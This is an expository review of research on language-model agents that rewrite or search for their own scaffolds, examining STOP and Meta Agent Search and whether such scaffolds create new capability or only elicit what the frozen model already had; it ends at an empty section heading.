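# Whether self-modified agent scaffolds create new capability or only elicit what the model already had

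## What a scaffold is, and what would count as new capability

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a command, but the scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model, has to run it. When an agent fixes a bug in a large program, the scaffold sends the model the bug report, runs the commands the model asks for, returns their output, and repeats this until the work is finished or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

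Until recently, engineers wrote scaffolds by hand. They read the records of failed runs, worked out what had gone wrong and changed the code. Several research groups have since handed that job to language models. Their systems search for better scaffold code or rewrite the scaffold they run in. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) go up, even though the model's weights, the numbers its training produced, never change.

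Researchers interpret such results in two ways. The new scaffold may elicit an ability the model already had, or it may create one, so that the agent can do something it couldn't do before. If scaffolds only elicit abilities, improvement should stop at the limit of what the model can already do, and anyone who tests a model in a poor scaffold will underestimate it. If scaffolds create abilities, agents could keep improving without a new model.

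### Base model and scaffold

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the base language model and Σ is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as the rules for routing a request. A change to Σ can alter what text the model sees, which actions it can take, and how the software turns the model's output into actions. A new tool, for instance, lets the model take an action it could not take before. So an agent with a frozen model does not obviously have a fixed set of abilities.

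Many papers from 2026 use "harness" where others use "scaffold". Hugging Face distinguishes the two slightly (the scaffolding is what the model works from, and the harness is the code that runs it) but notes that the makers of coding products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms and points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the scaffold together. Working out how much each contributed to a benchmark score therefore takes further experiments.

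### How a search changes a scaffold

The systems differ a good deal but share a loop. The search begins with a seed scaffold, usually a plain one. The agent attempts a set of tasks called the search set. A language model called the proposer reads the records of those attempts and writes a change to the scaffold. The system tests the changed agent and keeps or discards the change depending on the results. After some number of rounds, it returns an evolved scaffold. The model that attempts the tasks inside the scaffold is called the executor, and it may be the same model as the proposer.

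The seed scaffold in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) has a short prompt, a single tool for running shell commands, and an empty memory. The proposer has to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it will break, and the next round checks the predictions. Methods also differ in which changes they keep. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares four search methods, including A-Evolve and AHE. A-Evolve keeps a new version only if it outscores the version it came from. AHE keeps any version that completes a valid evaluation, so a good scaffold may descend from one that scored lower than its parent.

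The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, provides a small example (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). Its seed agent had an editing tool that could only show or replace a whole file. During the search, the agent acquired a tool that shows chosen lines and replaces one string of text with another. This might matter when the model has to fix one line in a 1,000-line file. With the old tool it must also retype the other 999 lines correctly, while with the new tool it types only the line that changes. If it garbles one line in every 2,000, an invented but modest rate, about 39% of its whole-file rewrites will contain an error in those 999 lines.

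The new tool also has drawbacks. According to *SWE-Edit* (2026), find-and-replace is efficient for local changes but fails when the spacing of the search text does not match the file exactly, and rewriting the whole file works better for thorough restructuring. A search therefore has to test whether the change helps.

The proposer and the executor in the same system can be different models, so they need separate names. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the scaffold and o3-mini solved the exercises. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) likewise defines two separate abilities, producing useful updates to a scaffold and benefiting from them.

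### Three senses of "new capability"

Suppose the agent with the line-editing tool scores higher. The executor may well have been able to identify the right correction with either tool. Whether the agent has a new capability depends on how "new capability" is defined, and there are at least three possible definitions.

The weakest kind of gain is in reliability, where the agent succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time. A stronger kind is in coverage, where it solves tasks it never solved before. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each and normally solves nine of them on every attempt. In one variation, the model loses capability: it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. In another, it can still solve the same number of tasks as before,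 but none of them on all four attempts. Reversing the first change would be a gain in coverage, and reversing the second would be a gain in reliability.

Even a clear gain in coverage need not involve new knowledge. *Beneath the Surface*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a task that asks the agent to recover a damaged database. The seed agent failed all eight times. In the run the paper examines, it lost the database's log of recent changes during inspection and then reconstructed the wrong values. The evolved agent copied the log before touching anything and succeeded seven times out of eight. This precaution was enough to produce the gain, and it required no fact about databases that the seed agent lacked.

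In the remaining sense, a scaffold creates new capability if the model and scaffold together can do something the model alone could not do, however it was used. This is the easiest of the three senses to satisfy. A language model that makes mistakes when it multiplies ten-digit numbers will make none if the scaffold passes the numbers to a calculator, so by this standard a calculator adds capability. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) deliberately builds this effect into its tasks. Its scaffold grows in stages, and each task requires at least one tool, skill or specialist agent added at that task's stage.

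If a calculator counts as new capability, the useful question is who supplied the program. *EvoIn* (2026) observes that a decision procedure can be implicit in the model or explicit in the scaffold. A search can move the procedure between the two or bring it in from outside. In an extreme case, an evolved scaffold stopped calling its model.

Sometimes the executor itself writes the program. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own scaffolds while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games with no instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote tools for comparing frames and tracking routes, and its score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. The model was able to write everything in those tools, given what it had seen of the game.

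In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a library of tools that other models then used and rarely needed to correct. If a weaker executor does better with such a library, part of the gain reflects knowledge from the stronger proposer, Opus 4.6.

People can also supply the program, sometimes indirectly. AHE normally includes a component that fetches outside scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues switched it off so that any gain would have to come from the search.

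The tests are the last possible source of new information. Each time the system runs a candidate scaffold and learns which tasks passed, it receives information about the right answers that neither the proposer nor the executor had. Even a proposer that guesses blindly will raise its score on those tasks if it keeps what passes. A gain on the search set is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a gain on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search.

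### Elicitation and latent capability

Eliciting a capability means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines capability elicitation for safety testing as finding the score that represents the model's full capabilities, as far as a motivated bad actor could reach them with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. According to the paper, there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done."

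If elicitation covers every improvement that leaves the weights alone, then every scaffold elicits by definition. The claim that scaffolds only elicit is testable only if elicitation is defined more narrowly. A latent capability is an ability that the base model has but does not reliably show under a given scaffold, and evidence that the model has it should come from somewhere other than the evolved scaffold's own success. The obvious test is whether the seed agent ever solves the task, given enough attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a related complaint about published evaluations, that a claim about what a model can do describes only one testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the ability.

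The same dispute has gone on for longer over reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers and does change the weights. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how both sides can be describing the same facts. If a problem has five steps that must all go right, and the steps succeed independently, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. It has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If the model instead gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%, and it will more likely than not succeed at least once in eight attempts.

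Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by whether the model can solve the whole problem. A critic may reply that the model could perform every step beforehand. The disagreement is partly about whether to count steps or whole tasks, and the same question applies to scaffolds. A line-editing tool raises the chance that each edit is free of errors. In a task with many edits, that alone could take the model from always failing to often succeeding. This gain would count as elicitation if we count steps, and as new coverage if we count whole tasks.

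### Measuring reliability and coverage

Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, researchers run each task several times and report two figures. Reliability, or avg@k, is the average success rate over k runs of each task. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs. With N tasks:

- avg@k = (number of successful runs) / (N × k)
- pass@k = (number of tasks with at least one success) / N

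If an agent solves a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If it solves a task in 30% of runs, its chance of at least one success in eight runs is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. If it solves a task in 5% of runs, its chance of failing all eight is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

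| Success rate per run | At least one success in 8 runs | No success in 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 57% | 43% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Eight failed runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't solve a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above about 31%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, by Wang and colleagues, uses this rule to estimate that after 128 failures the true rate is probably below 2.3%. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A long string of failures can also come from a broken task. Anthropic advises that this is the most likely cause when a leading model scores zero over many attempts. For example, the tests may expect a file in a location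 that isn't given in the instructions.

Chance also produces apparent gains in coverage. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any one run. If it runs eight times on every task, and then does the same again with nothing changed, on average about 22 tasks will go from no successes to at least one, and about 22 will go the other way. If a researcher had edited the scaffold in between and reported only the newly solved tasks, the edit would seem to have helped even if it had no effect.

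Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this kind of noise on real agents. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, switching to a different scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. The study tested finished products and no evolved scaffolds, but a difference between evolved scaffolds also means little until one knows how much results vary between runs of the same scaffold.

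The two measures can also move in opposite directions. An agent that solves each of ten tasks 40% of the time has an avg@8 of about 40% and a pass@8 of about 98%. If a new scaffold lets it solve nine of the tasks every time but makes the tenth impossible, avg@8 rises to 90% and pass@8 falls to 90%, so the agent is far more useful even though it can solve fewer tasks.

### What each reading predicts

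The two readings differ most clearly in their predictions about coverage. If a scaffold only elicits existing capability, avg@k should rise towards the coverage that the seed agent reaches with very many attempts, and that coverage should hardly change. If a scaffold creates capability, the evolved agent should solve tasks that the seed agent misses however often it tries. Both readings predict a higher avg@k and a higher pass@8. When a task's success rate goes from 5% to 50%, for example, the chance of at least one success in eight runs goes from about 34% to over 99%. A rise in pass@8 therefore does little to distinguish the readings until someone has run the seed agent many more times on the tasks in question.

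An equal-budget comparison gives the unmodified agent the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the evolved one. This makes the test fairer because evolved scaffolds may call the model more often per task, and the search itself uses many runs. Giving the unmodified agent more attempts is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task without changing the model. On the elicitation reading, the extra attempts should recover most of the gain, while on the creation reading they should fall short. Wang and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that a better scaffold should raise the success rate of single attempts, and not only help when tests are available to pick the best of several.

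Some obstacles are the same on every attempt, so retrying can't get past them, and this affects coverage as well. If the seed's viewing tool cuts off each file after line 500, the model will miss a bug on line 800 every time, although it might fix the bug at once if it could see it. Removing the cut-off would help more than any number of retries, but that is still elicitation. If repeated attempts match an evolved scaffold, that is good evidence against creation. A win for the evolved scaffold is weaker evidence for creation, because the scaffold may only have removed an obstacle of this kind, so one has to look at what it changed.

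The elicitation reading predicts that gains level off near what the base model can do under the best handling, and that models which already do well in a plain scaffold gain less from a better one. The creation reading predicts no such ceiling. Zhang and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as limited by its underlying model. But a search can also stall because the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left or because the proposer has run out of good ideas, which is consistent with both readings. It would help to test a stronger proposer with the same executor, because if scores then rise past the plateau, the executor was not what limited them.

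Model transfer, which means running an evolved scaffold unchanged on a different base model, cannot settle whether the scaffold adds capability or only elicits it, because both readings predict that transfer will often succeed. A program that adds something new should help any model able to call it, and a repair that removes a common obstacle, such as the need to retype whole files, should help any model hindered by it. Failure is nearly as ambiguous. Liu and Han found that one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The deficit coincided with Qwen answers that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. A fix for that problem would be pure elicitation and might do nothing for a model with shorter answers.

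Which tasks the receiving model improves on is better evidence than whether it improves at all. If the scaffold only elicits existing capability, the model should improve mainly on tasks it could already solve occasionally. If the scaffold contains a program that does the hard part, even a weak model should improve on tasks it failed in dozens of earlier attempts, provided it can operate the program. A transfer experiment can distinguish these cases only if it also measures the receiving model's performance in the seed scaffold over many runs.

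## The Self-Taught Optimizer: a scaffold that rewrites itself

The question of what a self-modified scaffold adds begins with the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). Researchers had already used language models to improve the prompts inside a fixed program. STOP gave the model the whole program to rewrite, including the code that called the model. Over several rounds, GPT-4 rewrote its own scaffold and the scores rose, while GPT-4's weights stayed the same. Later systems changed many of the parts (in Meta Agent Search, for example, one model designs agents for another), but *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, still describes STOP as the minimal form of the loop.

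### The algorithm

The central object in STOP is a program called an improver. It receives a task, which consists of a solution s (a piece of source code) and a utility function u that runs the code and scores it. With the help of a language model L, the improver tries to return a solution with a higher score:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Zelikman and colleagues' seed improver, I_0, is about 20 lines of Python. It puts the current solution and the utility function's source code into a prompt that asks for a "novel and non-trivial" improvement. It sends several copies of this prompt in one batch, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary), then scores every answer and returns the best one.

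To improve an improver in the same way, STOP needs a score for improvers. This is the meta-utility û, the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of downstream tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Since an improver is source code and û is a utility function, the two together make an ordinary task, and an improver can work on its own code:

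I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In the first round, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 for several new versions of itself. It tests each version on the downstream tasks, and the version whose solutions score highest becomes I_1. I_1 then improves itself the same way in the second round, so a good change in one round can make the next more productive. *MMLA-RSI* (2026) calls STOP a direct precedent for procedures that produce their own successors, but Zelikman and colleagues wrote that it is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

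A round can also make the improver worse. STOP picks the improver that does best on downstream tasks, assuming it will also be good at improving improvers, which may not be true. The seed improver also returns the best of its new proposals without comparing them with the original program, so if every proposal is worse, the round ends with a worse improver.

### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given 100 strings of ten bits, each with a label for whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions, such as 2, 5 and 9, is odd or even. A few of the labels are wrong. The program then has two seconds to work out the correct labels of 20 new strings. Guessing would get half of them right.

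Theorists conjecture that no efficient method exists for long strings. But with ten bits there are only 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, so a short program can try them all and keep the one that matches the most labels. A good improver therefore has to get GPT-4 to write such a program at least once, then select it by its score.

During the search, Zelikman and colleagues scored each solution on 20 instances of the puzzle. They put five identical copies of the task in D to even out the randomness in GPT-4's answers, and kept 50 fresh instances for the final test. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, its prompts had placeholders where the task would go, so the puzzle could influence the improver only through the scores.

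The seed improver started at 61%. Over five independent runs, the mean test score rose during the first three rounds, although the score in a single run could fall from one round to the next. The paper also gives two baselines, each from ten runs. Chain-of-thought prompting, with a single attempt and no scoring, reached 57.7% when only working code was counted and 49.6% when crashes were included. A greedy improver reached 64.2% by making as many attempts as it could, picking the best, and repeating from there until its budget ran out.

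The greedy improver is the more informative comparison because a programmer could write it in a few minutes. It beats the seed by about three points, mainly by using calls that the seed leaves unused, so at least that much improvement was available without self-modification. Its budget matches a single use of an improver and excludes the search, which took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run. Zelikman and colleagues treat the search as a one-time step that is worthwhile if people use the improver on many tasks.

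### Transfer to five other tasks

An improver tuned on one puzzle might be useless elsewhere. The paper includes a mathematical guarantee about this, but a weak one. With probability 1 − δ, every improver of up to l characters has an average score on n search tasks within ε of its expected score on new tasks from the same source, where

ε = √((l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. For an improver of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100, getting ε down to ten percentage points takes about 460,000 tasks. STOP searched with five copies of one task, so the evidence has to come from experiment.

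Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds on noisy parity, and ran it unchanged on five new tasks with GPT-4.

| Task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After evolved improver | Evolved minus seed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
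| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

The evolved improver beat the seed improver on all five tasks, but by very different amounts. In the 3SAT task, a program must find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions. The scoring code allows ten milliseconds per formula and gives zero for the whole set of 100 formulas if the program overruns even once, so candidates will tend to score either well or zero. The rise from 21.2% to 75.1% probably means the evolved improver found a fast enough program more often, but GPT-4 could evidently write one under the seed improver too. In the quadratic assignment task, which places facilities at locations to minimise costs, the starting solution was a standard optimisation program written by GPT-4, and the evolved improver added only 1.5 points to the seed improver's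 result.

The seed improver samples one batch of answers at temperature 0.7, while the evolved improver samples three batches, at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. (A later line recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but the loop has already fixed its three values, so the new ones go unused.) Both return the highest-scoring candidate, but the evolved improver tests about three times as many.

By a rough calculation, extra attempts alone could account for a little over half of the gain on both 3SAT and parity without noise. Suppose each batch either produces a program that solves 3SAT or produces nothing useful. The seed's score then implies a 21.2% chance of success per batch, and three batches would succeed with probability 1 − 0.788^3, or about 51%. The actual score was 75.1%. For parity, where a useless program still gets half the labels right, the same reasoning predicts 73%, and the actual score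 was 81.7%. The rest of each gain might come from the spread of temperatures, other changes to the code or chance. The transfer results have no figures for the greedy improver, which would have given more direct evidence.

### GPT-3.5 and Mixtral

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%, and the mean score fell. The mean score fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

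GPT-3.5 started ahead with the seed scaffold, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%, but was worse at rewriting it. GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate initial solutions that ran out of time, including a neural network trained for a thousand rounds. GPT-3.5's ideas for improving the scaffold were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. In one kind of failure, the new improver edited text at random, with a small chance of altering each line. If that chance is 2% (an invented figure), a ten-line solution stays unchanged 82% of the time, but a 50-line improver only 36% of the time. Such a method can look harmless on short programs and still ruin the improver when it edits its own code.

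Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, concludes from this contrast that a recursive structure isn't enough and that the base model must be capable of improving the mechanism. The results support that conclusion about writing scaffolds, but they are weaker evidence about using them, because each model both proposed the scaffolds and executed them. Running GPT-4's improver with GPT-3.5 would separate the two roles. Later studies address the use of scaffolds by examining whether stronger models gain less from better ones.

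All three models had the same seed, recursion and test feedback, but only GPT-4 reliably used them to produce a better improver. The other two lacked the ability to write a working search program, which GPT-4 had before the first round. This favours elicitation, though it doesn't show that a scaffold can never extend what the model can do. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that rewriting a scaffold can widen the range of programs a frozen model reaches, up to a ceiling set by its weights. Three rounds of gains on one puzzle are too few to test either part of that assumption.

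### Old search methods in a new place

GPT-4 proposed a variety of strategies for its improvers, including the textbook methods of beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Beam search, the most common, keeps the few best solutions so far and tries to extend each of them. Genetic algorithms combine and mutate solutions. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, and does so less often as the search goes on.

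The argument for novelty is that GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied these uses of beam search and genetic algorithms from the papers that introduced them. The training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021. Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold that resembles GPT-4's beam search, appeared in 2023, and the papers Zelikman and colleagues knew of that used genetic algorithms to improve prompts also came after the cutoff.

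The claim has limits, several of which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 did not invent the methods, and researchers had already used simulated annealing on a language task by 2020. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data. The first version of the paper said that several techniques were absent from that data, but the later version says only that researchers introduced them after the training cutoff. The seed prompt also asked for novelty, and the team chose its wording because it drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4.

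Applying an old search method to code still takes some understanding, and GPT-4 often got it wrong. Many of its genetic algorithms mutated programs by changing random characters, which almost always breaks them. A minority had the language model write the mutations, which makes the method workable for code. The successful proposals are good evidence of a latent capability, since they show that GPT-4 knew the search methods and could sometimes adapt them when prompted for a better improver.

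A scaffold made entirely of known methods can still change which tasks a model solves. One of GPT-4's less common strategies was to improve a program one function at a time. Suppose a program needs five functions and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Ten attempts at the whole program have about a 2.4% chance of producing a correct one. If the scaffold can test each function separately, the chance of getting all five right with ten attempts at each is (1 − 0.7^10)^5, or 87%. The model writes 50 functions in both cases. The scaffold adds no knowledge of how to write any of them, but the model now usually solves a task it almost always failed before.

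However, these ideas shouldn't get the credit for STOP's scores, because the system did not select every strategy that GPT-4 proposed. An improver may also be simpler than it looks. The paper prints one from the tenth round that keeps a list of the three best solutions and alternates between cautious and adventurous sampling. But its code writes the prompt once, before the loop begins, so GPT-4 receives the same starting program to improve every time and never receives the three best solutions. In practice, this improver makes repeated attempts at varying temperatures and keeps the original program if none of them scores higher.

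The proposals also became less creative over successive rounds, mostly refining an existing idea, for instance by storing scores to avoid recomputing them. This could equally reflect the model's limits or STOP's design, which keeps only one improver at a time, so a poor choice in one round carries into the next. Zelikman and colleagues call the unchanged language model a fundamental limitation, but they also did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts write by hand. If experts could get more out of the same GPT-4, then STOP had not reached the limit of what the model could do.

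## Meta Agent Search: one model designs agents for another

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, set out to show that a language model can design better scaffolds than experts write by hand. In their method, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4) is the proposer and writes new agents in code. The weaker GPT-3.5 is the executor and runs them. Unlike STOP, which kept one program at a time, Meta Agent Search keeps every design in an archive, which GPT-4o reads before it writes the next one. The instructions that guide GPT-4o stay fixed, so the system doesn't rewrite itself as STOP did. Hu and colleagues suggested self-rewriting as a next step, and all three later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

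### How the search works

The proposer, GPT-4o, starts with a framework of under 100 lines, which has functions for calling GPT-3.5 and formatting its prompts. It defines each agent by writing a single Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. The function can call GPT-3.5 any number of times, with any prompts and in any order.

The archive begins with hand-designed agents and their scores. One is chain-of-thought, a single call that asks for reasoning before the answer. Another, self-consistency, combines five chain-of-thought answers. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer, and in LLM Debate, several copies of the model argue. Each round then has four steps:

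1. GPT-4o reads the archive, describes an "interestingly new" agent and writes its code.
2. It reviews the proposal twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a resemblance to earlier designs.
3. GPT-3.5 runs the agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4o sees the error and tries to fix it, up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score, however low.

A run lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost $300 to $500, mostly for GPT-3.5's calls.

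The archive keeps weak designs because a later agent may combine ideas from several of them. Hu and colleagues' search on ARC is an example. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In round 3, GPT-4o proposed an agent that writes several answers, refines them and combines the best. GPT-4o added varied feedback in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and simulated human feedback in round 12. The best agent of the run used all of these ideas.

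### The best agent for ARC puzzles

ARC agents had to write a program for the rule, and the framework could run that program on the example grids. The best agent, which GPT-4o named the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes five separate programs.
2. The scaffold runs each one on the examples and drops any that gets none of them right.
3. For each surviving program, GPT-3.5 writes one review in the style of a human and three more as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
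4. GPT-3.5 revises each surviving program three times, and the scaffold tests every revision on the examples.
5. The scaffold ranks the programs by the number of examples they solve. GPT-3.5 sees the top three and writes a final program.

Each surviving program adds seven calls, so the agent makes 6 to 41 calls per puzzle. It solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent, solved 8.0%.

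The printed code does less than these steps suggest. To remove repetition from the feedback, it splits the text into single words and keeps one copy of each, in no particular order. A comment such as "the loop skips the last row of the grid" might reach the next step as "row grid loop last the of skips". The code does the same to the record of which examples failed. A revision also replaces the earlier version whenever it solves at least one example, even if the earlier version solved more. Hu and colleagues attribute the agent's gain to its "complex feedback mechanism", but did not test the agent without it. The gain may come mostly from writing up to 20 candidate programs and checking them against the examples.

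### Results on four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran separate searches on four sets of questions and tested the resulting agents on held-out questions. The reading comprehension score is F1, which is out of 100 and gives partial credit, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column comes from a second set of searches that started with an empty archive.

| Domain | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gain (points) | Search from an empty archive |
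|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 13.6 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 67.5 |
| Multi-task questions | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 | 68.5 |
| Graduate science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 32.7 |

The first two gains are large. The science gain may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval around 34.6 runs from 31.4 to 37.8 and includes the hand-designed agent's score.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what GPT-3.5 knows. On science and the multi-task questions, the model often lacks the knowledge to answer, and no arrangement of calls can supply it. On reading and mathematics, it knows enough but miscalculates or makes things up, and a good scaffold can catch such errors. One could call the first kind of task knowledge-limited and the second error-limited. This explanation is an early statement of the elicitation reading and its prediction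 that gains level off.

Hu and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, but other results in their paper support it. They ran their three best mathematics agents unchanged in other domains. In reading, the agents scored 70.4 to 71.9, above the best hand-designed agent's 65.8. In science, they scored 28.6 to 29.9, below the best hand-designed agent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best one reached 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On ASDiv, an easier set, the scores were 91.8% and 89.2%. The same scaffolds therefore helped most where GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that it had the knowledge to avoid.

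The searches that started from an empty archive also fit this explanation. In science and the multi-task questions, they scored within two points of the original searches, as one would expect near a ceiling. In mathematics, the search from an empty archive scored 14 points higher, so the original search had stopped well short of what GPT-3.5 could do.

The hypothesis doesn't predict whether scaffolds will help more or less as models improve. Hu and colleagues expect the lack of knowledge to matter less in better models, which would let scaffolds help more in science. But better models also make fewer careless errors for scaffolds to fix.

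### Transfer to other models

Hu and colleagues took the three ARC agents with the best test scores on GPT-3.5 and ran them on three other models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
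| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The paper's claim that the evolved agents "consistently outperform the hand-designed agents, with a substantial gap" holds on GPT-4o, where all three lead by 7 to 14 points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the three only match Self-Refine, a simple loop of criticism and revision. The third leads it by 9 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. On Claude 3 Haiku, one evolved agent does worse than Self-Refine, and the others lead by 2.0 and 3.4 points, with margins of error of about 3 points on each score. The best of the three evolved agents still beat the best hand-designed one on every model, but a user would have to test all three on a new model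 to benefit from that.

The GPT-3.5 column also overstates the evolved agents' performance, because Hu and colleagues chose these three from the run's 25 by their scores on the same 60 test puzzles. Some of the 25 will have scored well by luck. This problem affects the other columns less, since the choice did not depend on those models' answers.

GPT-4o wrote the agents, so in the GPT-4o column the proposer and the executor are the same model, and the gains can't come from a stronger proposer's knowledge. GPT-4o wrote scaffolds that raised its own score from 23% to as much as 37%, although GPT-3.5's results guided the search.

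Hu and colleagues also infer that GPT-3.5 is worse than the other models at judging and refining answers and needs more elaborate help, because the agent with the most complex feedback came first on GPT-3.5 and last on the others. But the three agents' scores on GPT-3.5 are within one point of each other, with margins of error near 4 points, so their order there means little. Self-Refine is better evidence that GPT-3.5 is bad at refining, because it added 14 points to chain-of-thought on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than one point on GPT-3.5.

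### Calls per question

For a fair comparison, Hu and colleagues wrote all the hand-designed agents in the same framework, but they did not equalise the number of model calls. Chain-of-thought makes one call, self-consistency samples five answers, and Self-Refine makes at most 11 calls. One of the science agents that GPT-4o designed makes 21. Four experts answer, each criticises the other three, all four revise, and a final call chooses the answer. The best ARC agent makes up to 41 calls, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it still did no better than Self-Refine.

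Extra calls alone probably don't explain the large gains in reading and mathematics. In mathematics, self-consistency with five answers scored 28.2%, compared with 28.0% for chain-of-thought with one, and the two were equally close in reading, so the way an agent arranges its calls seems to matter. But five samples are weak evidence of how 20 or 40 would perform, and readers can't count the winning mathematics agent's calls because the paper doesn't print that agent. Later studies compared agents at equal budgets.

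One of these, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), also found a fault in how such searches choose their winner. It allowed every scaffold ten calls per question on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, with GPT-4.1-nano as the executor. On the test questions, a hand-written majority vote beat the agent that Meta Agent Search had selected. Gideoni and colleagues blame small validation sets, which let agents win by luck. If 30 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and a search scores each of them once on 128 questions, as Hu and colleagues did in three of their domains, the best of the 30 will score about 59% on average. A held-out test corrects the inflated score, but the search may already have rejected a better agent.

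Gideoni and colleagues also tried a stronger proposer, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but got worse agents, often because the code failed when drawing plots.

### Whether the proposer learns from earlier agents

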